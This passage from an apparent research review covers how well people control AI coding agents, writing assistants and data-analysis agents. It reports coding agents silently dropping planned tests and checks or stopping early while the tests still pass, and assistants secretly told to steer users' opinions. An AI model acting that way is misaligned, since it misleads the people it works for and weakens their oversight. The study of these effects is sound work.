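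Developers made 83 requests with Waypoint and 54 with the native plan modes. The kinds of request differed too:

| What the developer asked for | Waypoint | Native plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or other evidence | 20 | 6 |
| A change in what the software does | 15 | 7 |
| A particular way of building it | 6 | 7 |
| A change in how the plan is presented | 7 | 12 |
| A change in how the agent or session runs | 2 | 8 |

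The remaining requests were mostly questions, requests for more detail and approvals. People using Waypoint seem to have spent less effort on making the plan readable and more on its substance. But they still reviewed selectively, and in 7 of the 32 sessions the developer made no requests.

### Following 51 commitments into the code

Felder and colleagues checked whether the agents did what the reviewers had added to the plans, whereas the audits described earlier checked whether agents went through the planned steps. They found 51 requests that had entered an accepted plan as a commitment about behaviour, construction or testing, and traced each one into the code, the tests and the agent's record. The agents carried out 31 of 33 commitments (94 per cent) with Waypoint, compared with 11 of 18 (61 per cent) with the native plan modes.

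| What the developer added | Planned with | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep deleted bookmarks for 30 days and show how many remain | Waypoint | Did both |
| Set the order of the list on the server | Waypoint | Set it after the page had loaded, which the plan had ruled out |
| Compare the finished work with every requirement | Native | Never made the comparison |
| Use a shared module to avoid changing 83 places in the code one by one | Native | Built the module, used it in one place and edited the others separately |

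Of the seven commitments that agents dropped after native planning, six concerned tests, final checks or staged delivery, and the seventh was the shared module. None concerned what the software should do for its users. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that coding agents tend to skip validation on harder problems. A user might never notice a missing check, but it can be the only thing that would have exposed another unwanted choice. One of Waypoint's two failures was easier to see. The agent wrote the server code for a restore feature but left out the interface the developer had requested.

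Better review may not explain the gap between 94 and 61 per cent. Waypoint also instructed the agent to check its work against the plan's criteria during implementation and to record evidence, which may have caused the gap regardless of how well the developer had reviewed the plan. The two sets also contained different kinds of commitments, and all 51 commitments came from 13 people. Felder and colleagues therefore report the counts without a statistical test.

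Nobody knows which of these commitments the agents would have fulfilled anyway, and this is a bigger gap in the evidence. The 30-day limit probably depended on the developer, since the ticket made automatic deletion optional and another developer might have chosen a week or no limit. Felder and colleagues also had agents implement the features 16 times without any plan. Reporting how many of the 51 commitments those versions met would have helped to answer this question, but they do not give that number.

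All 32 planned implementations passed every test of the ticket's requirements, and so did the 16 without a plan. These tests covered the database and the server, but not what users see on the screen. In one session with a native plan mode, the agent stopped after the server work and omitted the planned changes to the web and mobile apps. Its code also failed an automatic check for mismatched data types. A developer who looked only at the ticket tests would still have considered the work finished.

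Developers felt more in control with Waypoint than with native planning (4.13 against 3.25 out of 5) and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan (3.88 against 3.38). Fifteen of the 16 believed that Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do, but their scores on a short quiz did not differ significantly between Waypoint and native planning. The quiz is weak evidence against their belief, because only one of its three questions was about the plan and the other two were about the existing code. Still, the study provides no objective evidence that developers understood more of what they were approving.

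Reviewing and revising a plan took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it, including the time the agent spent on revisions. Implementation was also slower and cost $4.15 per run instead of $3.29. For most employers, the ten extra minutes of a developer's time would cost much more than the extra 86 cents. Several participants would have been happy to accept the extra time and expense for a large feature but not for a small fix.

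### Answering questions before reading code

Reviewing a plan requires people to spot the decisions in it. Kasibatla, Rothkopf and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, tried asking people about the decisions one at a time. In their example, an agent's plan for academic conference software might include hiding reviewers' names from authors. This sounds sensible, and a reader could easily approve it without noticing that reviewers will still see the authors' names.

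Aporia, their tool, turns this into a yes-or-no question: "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" It shows arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code, and the programmer can add a comment, for example that authors' names should be hidden too. The answers go into a list called the Decision Bank, where programmers can change them or add decisions of their own. Aporia also writes a set of tests for each decision and runs them on the finished code. These tests serve the same purpose as Mitsui's decision pins, but they are based on a rule the programmer has approved rather than on a single example.

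Kasibatla and colleagues had fourteen programmers each work on one feature with Aporia and another with Claude Code. Both tools used the same underlying model, and participants had 25 minutes per feature. One feature controlled who could see which information about a paper, and the other helped organisers choose reviewers. The researchers deliberately left both tasks open-ended. With Aporia, participants made 13.5 times as many decisions in answer to the assistant's questions as they did with Claude Code, and about three times as many decisions overall.

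Afterwards, participants described the rules their software followed, without looking at the code or running the program. Kasibatla and colleagues compared these descriptions with what the code did. On average, 4.7 per cent of the rules that people described after using Aporia contradicted the code, compared with 12.1 per cent after using Claude Code. One participant believed that people unconnected to a paper could not see any of it, but anyone with an account could open the PDF. This would matter to a conference that receives unpublished research.

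The code also contained rules that participants did not mention. These averaged 1.7 per program with Aporia and 2.6 with Claude Code, a difference that could be due to chance. One participant described who was eligible to review a paper but did not mention that the software listed eligible reviewers alphabetically. If busy organisers tend to pick from the top of the list, people whose names come early in the alphabet will be assigned more reviews.

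These comparisons measure what people know about their software, which is not quite the same as control, because someone can correctly describe a rule they would never have chosen. But people can hardly correct a rule they don't know about. Having to describe the rules made some participants realise how much they had missed. Seven voiced doubts about the design they had made with Claude Code, and one of them regretted not being more careful when approving the plan. Kasibatla and colleagues did not see this with Aporia.

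A tool that asks the questions can also influence the answers. One participant would normally have rejected a limit of three reviewers per paper, but accepted it because Aporia showed that the existing code already had one. That may have been useful information, or it may have made an earlier programmer's arbitrary choice look like the participant's own decision. Another participant admitted to clicking "yes" on some questions without much thought, and several found some questions irrelevant. The number of decisions therefore overstates how much more people deliberated.

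The tests were less successful than the questions. Eleven of the 14 participants did not always engage with the tests, although some used the test names as reminders of what to try by hand. Aporia can record only decisions that a test can check, and it is designed for people to settle on a goal before any code exists. Three participants had trouble changing direction once they had started. Self-reported workload did not differ significantly between Aporia and Claude Code.

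Yes-or-no questions would suit the landlord quite well. "Should the letter commit to a date for the new boiler?" takes a few seconds to answer, and the landlord doesn't have to think of the question. But this works only if the system recognizes that the boiler is worth asking about and doesn't also ask dozens of questions about commas and greetings.

### Staying involved during the work

Other tools let people keep making decisions after the agent has started. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) is a document editor in which a researcher and an agent share a plan. The researcher can assign each step to either of them, pause after a step, edit its results and change the steps that follow. Sixteen computer science researchers each worked on two open questions from their own projects, one with Cocoa and one with a chat assistant that used the same underlying agent. They rated Cocoa easier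 to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chat assistant. Ratings of ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly.

Participants left most of the agent's proposed steps unchanged. They edited about a third and reassigned about a sixth. But they spent 15.2 per cent of the session working on the agent's intermediate results, compared with 3.1 per cent in the chat. One participant reran a search to cover the publications they preferred, then updated the plan to reflect the new results. Others added a follow-up step or dropped a line of inquiry after seeing what the agent had found. These changes are some of the most direct support for the view that people learn what they want during the work, so a plan approved at the start cannot reflect it.

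In the lab, most participants gave nearly every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because they had little time. Seven of them later used Cocoa for a week on their own research and kept more steps for themselves, such as developing arguments or formulating the main idea. One participant often kept the last step because it concerned the project's main innovation, which they did not trust the agent to handle. Short lab sessions may therefore exaggerate how much work people are willing to hand over when they care about the result.

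*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) tests Pista, an AI agent for Microsoft Excel. Pista pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. The user can then ask about the step, correct it, or try an alternative without losing the original. Sixteen people used both Pista and a version without these features. With Pista, they felt more in control and gave more detailed explanations of what the agent had done. But they met about the same share of the tasks' requirements, 53 per cent with Pista and 50 per cent without it.

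Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better ways of reviewing finished work are not enough. Their results don't quite establish this. They chose unambiguous tasks with five scored parts each, so participants had little room to want different things, and the scores measure correctness more than control. One participant also trusted Pista enough to feel less need to check its work thoroughly. If that is common, pausing at each step could make people feel more in control while they check its work less.

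In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's actions at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.54 per cent compared with confirming only at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred the intermediate checks. The time saving is plausible for long tasks, where an early mistake can spoil everything the agent does afterwards.

None of these three experiments compares reviewing only the plan with also staying involved during execution. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they could have included a version of Cocoa in which people edited the plan but could not intervene later. Of the studies described here, only the one by He and colleagues varied people's involvement in planning and execution separately. It found more consistent benefits from involvement in execution than in planning, although the improvement in success was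 statistically significant only for the trip to Japan.

### Small samples and unfamiliar code

The studies of Waypoint, Aporia, Cocoa and Pista each had 14 to 16 people in their main comparison. When 16 people each try two tools, a difference must be at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation for a standard statistical test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. That is a large effect for a change of interface. The similar quiz scores with Waypoint and the similar success rates with Pista therefore do not rule out a moderate benefit, or even a moderate harm.

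A few cases are enough to show that a correct plan can lead to the wrong trip, and that an implementation can pass every test for the ticket while missing much of the planned work. The studies do not measure how often either happens in ordinary use. For example, the result of 11 of 18 commitments does not show that Claude Code and Codex generally ignore 39 per cent of what developers add to their plans.

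The people who built these tools also evaluated them, and participants could usually guess which version was new, though Kasibatla and colleagues tried to limit this by calling the tools Assistant-1 and Assistant-2. Politeness or novelty could easily raise participants' ratings of how in control they felt by half a point, but it is much less likely to make someone describe an access rule correctly or to put a 30-day limit into the code. The traced commitments and the comparisons between descriptions and code therefore deserve more weight than the ratings, though they also come from few people.

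In the studies of Waypoint and Aporia, developers also worked on software they did not know. They could not have known about a restriction in another team's wiki, and they had little reason to care whether deleted bookmarks stay in the bin for 30 days or 60. People who own the code would presumably notice more problems and object to more of the agent's choices. But the participants had a single task and knew that researchers were recording them, while the developers Felder and colleagues interviewed often skimmed plans in their daily work. The participants were therefore probably about as attentive as reviewers get, but they knew rather little about what mattered in the software.

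None of these studies gave the same starting plan to people who wanted different things, which would be a sharper test of control. With the bookmark manager, for example, half of the developers could want deleted bookmarks to disappear after a week and half could want to keep them forever, and the researchers would not tell them to mention this preference. The share of finished programs that matched their developer's preference would show how much control review gave developers over that choice.

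## Experiments on writing with AI

Experiments on writing come close to reversing that test. They give similar people assistants that lean in different directions and compare the texts, rather than giving one assistant to people who want different things. Any consistent difference between the texts comes from the assistant. The different letters that fit the landlord's outline show how much room prose leaves for such differences.

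### Assistants that take a side

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large experiment of this kind. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue their text whenever they paused, and they could accept its words by pressing a key. About half of the people with an assistant had one with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society, and the others had one instructed to argue that it is bad.

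Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. Compared with people who wrote alone, those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so the groups should have held similar views beforehand. The difference between their posts therefore came from a setting that participants didn't choose and couldn't see.

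This happened even though most people did much of the writing themselves. They wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, wrote 25 per cent together with the assistant and accepted only 11.5 per cent whole. Haste explains part of the effect. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistant moved posts by 0.38 among people who finished within 160 seconds. It still moved them by 0.20 among people who spent four to six minutes, which is ample time to write five sentences.

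The assistant also affected what people said they believed. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of those who had used the assistant that favoured social media called social media good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations and the posts by about 0.5, so some people probably wrote posts that were closer to the assistant's view than their own opinions were.

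Among participants whose own view the assistant argued against, only 30 per cent recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced, and about 20 per cent thought it had influenced their argument. "The process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). The team found a similar effect when it repeated the experiment on another topic.

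Jakesch and colleagues made the bias strong on purpose, and 86 per cent of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions took the intended side. They also chose a subject on which few people have firm views. An ordinary assistant's suggestions would presumably be less biased on most topics, so their usual influence is probably smaller than these numbers suggest.

### Whether warnings help

If the problem is that people don't notice the bias, telling them about it should help. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested this in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

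In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. On a five-point scale, those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. Another group, who read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, shifted less. New information therefore can't explain the whole shift, and writing alongside the suggestions seems to add to it.

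Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent of people who accepted none of the suggested words. This comparison is less reliable than the others because people chose for themselves whether to accept suggestions. But those who rejected every argument for testing were probably already more sceptical of tests, which would make a shift in favour of testing harder to detect.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers warned some of them beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others right afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in opinions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues had modelled the messages on those in real AI products, according to a passage quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues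 still shifted*, so a standard disclaimer may do little to protect a writer. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear next to the suggestion. The experiments measured only short-term effects, and nobody knows whether the shifts last or build up.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) seems, judging by its title, to report a more hopeful result. But relying less on an assistant might not be enough, since people who used none of its words also shifted.

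AI suggestions do not always change what people write. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) cites a study by Baumler and Daumé in which people wrote stories while a model suggested single words that went against common stereotypes. The stories still leaned towards the stereotypes. A writer given a single word still has to build the sentence around it, which may be why these suggestions had less effect than the whole sentences about social media.

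Developers can also steer writers for a purpose many people would support. The University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes an experiment in which people read the résumés of two closely matched candidates, Jennifer and John, then evaluated them from memory. To interrupt gender bias as people wrote, the assistant suggested phrases about Jennifer to some participants, such as "analytical and logical approach". A manager might well welcome such suggestions, but the developer would still have chosen their direction. If a manager calls Jennifer analytical because the software suggested it, the evaluation depends on the developer's wishes at least as much as on the manager's.

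### A trial where people chose how to use the assistant

Ordinary AI assistants aren't instructed to take a side on most topics. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assistant without such instructions changes the meaning of what people write. They asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked.

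Twelve people refused to have the model generate any of their essay. Abdulhai and colleagues classed as light users the 28 of the 55 who reported generating less than 40 per cent of their text with the model and whose chat records were consistent with that. They classed the other 27 as heavy users.

Another AI model then judged whether each essay answered yes, answered no or stayed neutral. The paper's best-known result is that heavy use led to "a nearly 70% increase" in neutral essays. Elsewhere it describes a "70% change in the argumentative stance of essays", which sounds as if seven writers in ten had switched position. The statistics support only the first claim. If the reported test compares the shares of neutral essays, its result fits a rise from roughly 42 per cent among people who wrote alone to 71 per cent among heavy users. That is a relative increase of nearly 70 per cent but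 a gap of 29 percentage points, or about eight more neutral essays among the 27 heavy users than if they had stayed neutral as often as people who wrote alone.

Access to the model was assigned at random, but people chose whether to use it heavily. Those with no firm view on money and happiness may be more inclined to let the model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. It would be safer to compare all 55 people with access to the 45 without. If light users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group did, the rate among all 55 would be about 56 per cent. That is 14 points above the control group, a gap too small to distinguish reliably from chance in a trial of this size.

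Still, one light user's exchange with the model shows how an essay could become more neutral. Asked how money leads to happiness, the model called the relationship "complex and multifaceted" before listing some benefits. The participant used several of these benefits to argue that money "can certainly lead to happiness", while adding that it is not the main factor. Someone who had asked for a finished essay might have received one that hedged more and took a weaker position.

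Heavy users rated their essays as significantly less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote alone did, but they were about as satisfied with them. Light users' ratings were similar to the control group's, and so was the content of their essays. Using a model for information or advice therefore seems to let writers decide more of the argument themselves, though people who use it this way may be the ones who already know what they want to argue.

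### Editing a finished draft

Many people write the text themselves and ask AI only to improve it. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students reported using AI for 59 of 129 proposal drafts. They used it to improve their writing in 39 of these cases and to generate part or all of the essay in only 8. A complete draft specifies far more than an outline, so an AI editing it should have little left to decide.

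Abdulhai and colleagues tested this with 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after receiving feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without the feedback, and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

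To measure changes in meaning, they used software that turns a text into a long list of numbers called an *embedding*. Texts with similar content get similar lists. They reduced each list to two numbers, plotted each draft as a point, and drew an arrow from the first draft to the revision. A longer arrow means a larger *semantic shift*.

The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' arrows were longer and mostly pointed the same way, into a part of the map where no student's essay lay. The common direction matters more than the distance because it shifts everyone's argument the same way. If edits moved essays in random directions, some writers would end up more critical of self-driving cars and others less. In the examples that Abdulhai and colleagues inspected, the shift favoured the cars.

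The size of the shift depended heavily on the instruction. The table gives one embedding model's figures for three of the five instructions. Each range in the table covers revisions with and without the expert's feedback.

| Instruction | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Revise for grammar | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Rewrite, keeping to a similar word count | 0.31–0.35 | 0.24–0.29 |
| Expand on the ideas with more detail and depth | 0.35 | 0.36–0.38 |

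Abdulhai and colleagues call the middle instruction "minimal" and describe it as asking only for necessary corrections, but the prompt told the model to "rewrite this essay". Their claim that even minimal edits cause large shifts therefore has little bearing on what happens when someone asks for light edits. The grammar edits are the better test of that, and they shifted the essays much less.

Even so, a grammar edit could change what an essay argued. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, and concluded that perhaps America was not ready for them. Asked to revise for grammar, Claude wrote "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", followed by the claim that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The edit reversed the student's reason, which no longer supports the conclusion. It also dropped the "perhaps"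 and turned an objection to the cars into a condition for introducing them.

The expert's feedback may partly explain edits like this one. It covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so it conflicted with the request to fix the grammar. The shift from grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5 mini, measured with a second embedding model, roughly tripled when the feedback was added. A person who asks only for grammar corrections, without supplying feedback, should therefore see smaller changes.

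General revisions also removed much of the writer's voice and reasoning. When students revised their own essays, the share of each type of word usually changed by less than 5 per cent, whereas the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent and added 57 to 90 per cent more adjectives. In one essay, a student listed four arguments against self-driving cars before concluding in favour of them. GPT-5 mini reduced all four to a remark that the technology is "imperfect" and needs regulation. It kept the student's conclusion but left out that the student had weighed the possible losses to other industries.

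*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reached a milder conclusion from more than 880,000 texts. When models polish or rewrite a text, they keep its core content but make styles more alike, and variation in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50 per cent. Both results can be true. An essay on self-driving cars can keep its topic and most of its points while one reason is reversed, and an average over thousands of texts would barely change. Embeddings can also miss such a reversal, because they can move a long way when the tone becomes formal and barely move when someone swaps "benefits" and "drawbacks", so neither measure can replace a reader who knows what the writer meant.

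Abdulhai and colleagues also compared about 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, choosing papers that had one review by a person and one that a detector attributed entirely to AI. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43 out of 10, compared with 4.13 for the human reviews. (The gap is 0.3 points, though the abstract calls it "a full point".) The reviews differed more in their criteria. Human reviewers were more than twice as likely to list poor clarity as a weakness, while the AI reviews focused more on reproducibility and whether methods would work at larger scale. A reviewer who asks AI to review a paper probably doesn't specify what makes a paper good, so the criteria come from the model and can affect whether the work gets published.

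### How much the writer supplies

Abdulhai and colleagues found the largest shifts when models expanded a draft or completed an essay from its first paragraph, and the smallest when models corrected the grammar of a full draft. This would be expected if meaning depends on many small choices, because someone who hands over a finished essay has made far more of them than someone who hands over an opening paragraph. However, the instructions also differed between tasks, so the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the amount of text provided.

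Dhillon and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the length of AI suggestions. People wrote without AI, with suggestions for the next sentence, and with suggestions for the next paragraph. Sentence suggestions did not significantly improve quality or productivity, but paragraph suggestions clearly improved both. The longer suggestions also made people less satisfied by undermining their independence, according to the summary by Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025) in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*.

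Writers who want both help and control face a trade-off. A suggestion for the next few words saves little effort because the writer has already decided most of the sentence. A suggested paragraph saves a lot because the AI chooses which reason comes first, what example to use and how confident to sound. An essay that graders rate as better can also argue something the writer would not have argued, and quality scores would not reveal this.

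*Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (Arnold and Kim, 2025) proposes a measure of how much a writer leaves to the system. This *amplification ratio* is the entropy of the system's output divided by the entropy of the user's input. Entropy is roughly the amount of choice in a text, counted in bits. Picking one of two equally likely options takes one bit, and picking one of eight takes three. If the landlord's outline contained 200 bits of choice and the letter 1,000, the ratio would be 5. A one-line request for a complete essay has a very high ratio, and so does a click on "Accept".

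They then sketch a tool with a low ratio. At each step, it offers several possible next phrases and waits for the writer to choose one or type their own. In their example, an editor is revising an encyclopedia article about a book. The tool offers "revolutionized", "presents" and "is", and the editor chooses "presents" to avoid exaggerating. The next suggestions are "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking". The editor rejects all three and stops to work out what is notable about the book. The editor might not have noticed "a groundbreaking approach" in a finished draft.

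Arnold and Kim had tested the tool only informally, and they acknowledge that people could tap through its suggestions without thinking. The ratio also gives every bit equal weight, even though the words "by June", which take only a few bits, could matter more to the landlord than the rest of the letter.

*TreeWriter* (2026) evaluates a tool whose features include expanding the points of an outline into paragraphs, which is very close to the landlord's situation. Its questionnaire asks writers whether expanding the points was easy and whether they felt "in full control over the edits and final content". The answers would show whether writers felt in control, but not whether they had overlooked a promise in a paragraph.

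### Where writers think authorship lies

Whether people feel this as a loss depends on what they think makes a text theirs. Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, interviewed nine professional creative writers and nine non-professionals with some creative writing experience after each had spent 15 minutes writing with AI. The non-professionals tended to base ownership on ideas. One compared the AI to a book's editor, who is not its author, since the ideas come from the writer. The professionals tended to care more about style and wording. One no longer felt like the author once the AI was putting language directly into the piece.

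Reza and colleagues found a similar divide in interviews with 15 writers. Those who focus on content, such as academics, most wanted control over planning, while those who focus on form, such as novelists and poets, wanted control over turning plans into sentences and revising them. Both studies are small, and Carrera and colleagues recruited partly through one researcher's circle of literary writers. But they suggest that a division of labour that suits one person can take away the work another most wants to control. A landlord who thinks like the non-professionals would feel the letter was theirs once they had written the five lines.

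Feeling in control is only weakly connected to having influence. Carrera and colleagues gave participants one of three interfaces that all worked nearly the same way. One had menus for tone and style and sliders for creativity and length, none of which did anything. Participants still considered these controls important, and one said she felt better because they gave her more control over her work. In the interviews, the most common sign of control was the ability to edit, which was real: "I kept the parts I liked, I deleted the parts I didn't like."

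Writers' sense of ownership rises to some extent with the effort they put in. *AnchoredAI* (2025) cites research by Joshi and Vogel in which people who wrote longer prompts felt more invested in the result, and another study in which people felt less ownership as the AI contributed more, but still called themselves the authors. Some of this may reflect fairness about who did the work. But a writer can feel ownership of a text without knowing whether it favors a view they didn't intend. Participants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment wrote most of their own sentences, which should have made the posts feel like theirs, yet the posts still followed the assistant's opinion.

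### Rejecting suggestions and welcoming them

A defender of AI assistance can answer that writers are free to reject what the AI suggests, just as the landlord can delete a promise before posting the letter. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of the people with an assistant accepted no suggestions, and those who probably disagreed with it accepted fewer. The light users in Abdulhai and colleagues' trial took advice and kept their own voice.

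Many changes are also improvements. People ask for an edit because they think their draft could be better, so a revision that changed nothing would be a failure. Abdulhai and colleagues want AI to produce the text that people would have written with enough time and effort, and use the students' own revisions as the standard. That standard is too strict for people who know they write poorly. A student might have preferred GPT-5 mini's version, including its tidier argument, but the experiment couldn't test this because the students never saw the models' versions. Showing students both versions and asking which changes they would keep, and which they would pay to undo, would separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

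The power to reject AI suggestions is useful only to the extent that people notice the ones they would want to reject. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 people who each wrote a cover letter under time pressure, using an assistant that sometimes suggested text with deliberate spelling or grammar errors. All of them first watched a video on how to use the assistant, and for half of them the video also explained how it worked. That half understood the system better, but they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions, and their letters contained more grammatical errors. Rismani and colleagues suspect that understanding the tool made people trust it too much.

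The participants had little experience with AI writing tools, so regular users might do better. But a misspelled word is about the easiest mistake to spot in a job application letter. A reversed reason in correct English is harder to spot, and a missing argument is harder still. AI assistance may also make people less inclined to revise. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), writers with AI assistance made significantly fewer edits than those without it.

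Asking whether writers endorse the finished text is a less reliable check for control when the assistant also affects their opinions. Suppose someone is undecided about standardised tests, writes an essay with an assistant that favours them, and afterwards agrees with every line. The essay passes the check, but with an assistant that opposed the tests, the same person might have written the opposite essay and endorsed that one. People also change their minds when they write alone or talk to a friend, and not every such change is a loss of control. This case differs because the writer didn't know the assistant was pushing a view, and in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment, knowing about the push didn't help.

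### Copyright and control over expression

Under copyright law, a person needs a certain amount of control over a work to count as its author. Copyright protects the expression of ideas, not the ideas themselves, so it applies to the choices that an outline leaves open. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors, given how generally available systems worked at the time. The Office reasoned that a prompt mostly conveys ideas and the system determines how to express them.

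The Office illustrated this with a prompt for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The image had all of these, but the prompt did not specify the cat's breed, colouring or pose, or ask for the human hand that held the newspaper. According to the Office, writing a longer prompt or trying again many times does not solve the problem, because the user is still waiting to see what the system does. Choosing the best result does not solve it either, because approving something that a machine made does not by itself make a person its author.

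Copyright can still cover a person's own text or drawing if it remains recognisable in the output, and it can also cover creative editing or arrangement of AI material. The student who wrote an essay and had AI correct the grammar would keep a copyright claim, but the landlord with five lines probably wouldn't have one.

The artist Jason Allen takes the opposite view. He won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with an image he made in Midjourney, after what he said were at least 624 rounds of prompts and revisions. On this view, someone who keeps going until the picture matches what they had in mind has controlled it, even if they could not predict each attempt. Others who argue along these lines cite Jackson Pollock, who could not foresee where every drop of paint would land. The US Copyright Office replied that Pollock chose the colours and layers and moved the paint with his own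 body. The Beijing Internet Court had already sided with a user in 2023, finding that choosing prompts and adjusting settings had made an AI image that person's original work.

The legal standard differs from the landlord's idea of control. A landlord who cares only about the amount, the date and avoiding new promises could get all three without holding copyright in any of the text. A poet could dictate a poem's theme, form and mood and still agree with the Copyright Office that the wording is what counts.

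In March 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the sole author of a picture, so the appeals court did not have to decide how much control a person must have when using one. Allen's lawsuit against the Copyright Office, which he filed in Colorado in 2024, is about whether 624 rounds of instructions are enough.

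## Data analyses repeated with the same question and data

A letter or a picture has no single correct version, so people can reasonably disagree about whether its details are wrong. Data analysis should leave less room for disagreement, because a research question usually has an answer and a plan can specify the dataset, the hypothesis and even exactly which number to report. If many analysts follow the same plan without making mistakes and still reach different answers, the differences must come from choices the plan left open.

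### Twenty-nine teams and one dataset

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) first tried this with people, asking 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Every team received the same records of 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and of the referees they had played under during their careers. Two people had rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

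The teams' median estimate was that players with the darkest skin had 31 per cent higher odds of a red card than players with the lightest skin (an odds ratio of 1.31). Estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 would mean that skin tone made no difference. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players, and the other nine found no significant effect in either direction.

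That range makes the disagreement look larger than it was. The highest estimate was imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, and 22 of the 29 estimates lay between 1.10 and 1.48. The teams mostly agreed on the rough size of the effect but disagreed on whether the evidence was strong enough to establish it. That disagreement would still matter to a football association deciding whether to act.

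Many of the teams' choices had more than one good answer. For example, some leagues may have stricter referees, which is a reason to adjust for a player's league. But the data listed only the league and club each player was in when the data were collected, while the red cards covered his whole career. Adjusting for league therefore assigns many cards to the wrong league. Ten teams adjusted for league or club anyway, and one team leader's reanalysis suggested that this was why some of them found no significant result.

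The teams also had to decide whether to adjust for a player's position, and how to allow for the same players and referees appearing in the data many times. Together they used 21 different sets of control variables. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this kind of branching in analysis choices "the garden of forking paths". The teams' expertise, their prior beliefs and other teams' ratings of their work did not readily explain why their results differed.

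### AI analysts with a fixed target

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) replaced the teams with AI agents. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. It decided by itself how to clean the data, which variables to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. This plan was more precise than the one Silberzahn and colleagues gave their teams, who could also choose what to measure.

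The agents worked on three questions, and in each, a different choice helped separate the agents told to be sceptical from those told most strongly to find support.

| Question | Quantity to report | Choice that separated the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Do referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players? | Difference in the chance of a red card | Whether to allow for repeated observations of the same player |
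| Does AI assistance make programmers slower? | Percentage change in the time a task takes | Whether to remove unusually long or short times |
| Do people who watch more TV news have policy views that fit their ideology better? | Link between viewing and the mismatch between the two | Whether to weight the survey to match its sampling |

The first of these choices can change the conclusion even when the estimate stays the same. Suppose an agent finds that dark skin raises the chance of a red card by 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.1. The estimate is three standard errors from zero, which most readers would accept as strong evidence. If allowing for repeated observations raises the standard error to 0.2, the same estimate is 1.5 standard errors from zero, and most readers would call it inconclusive.

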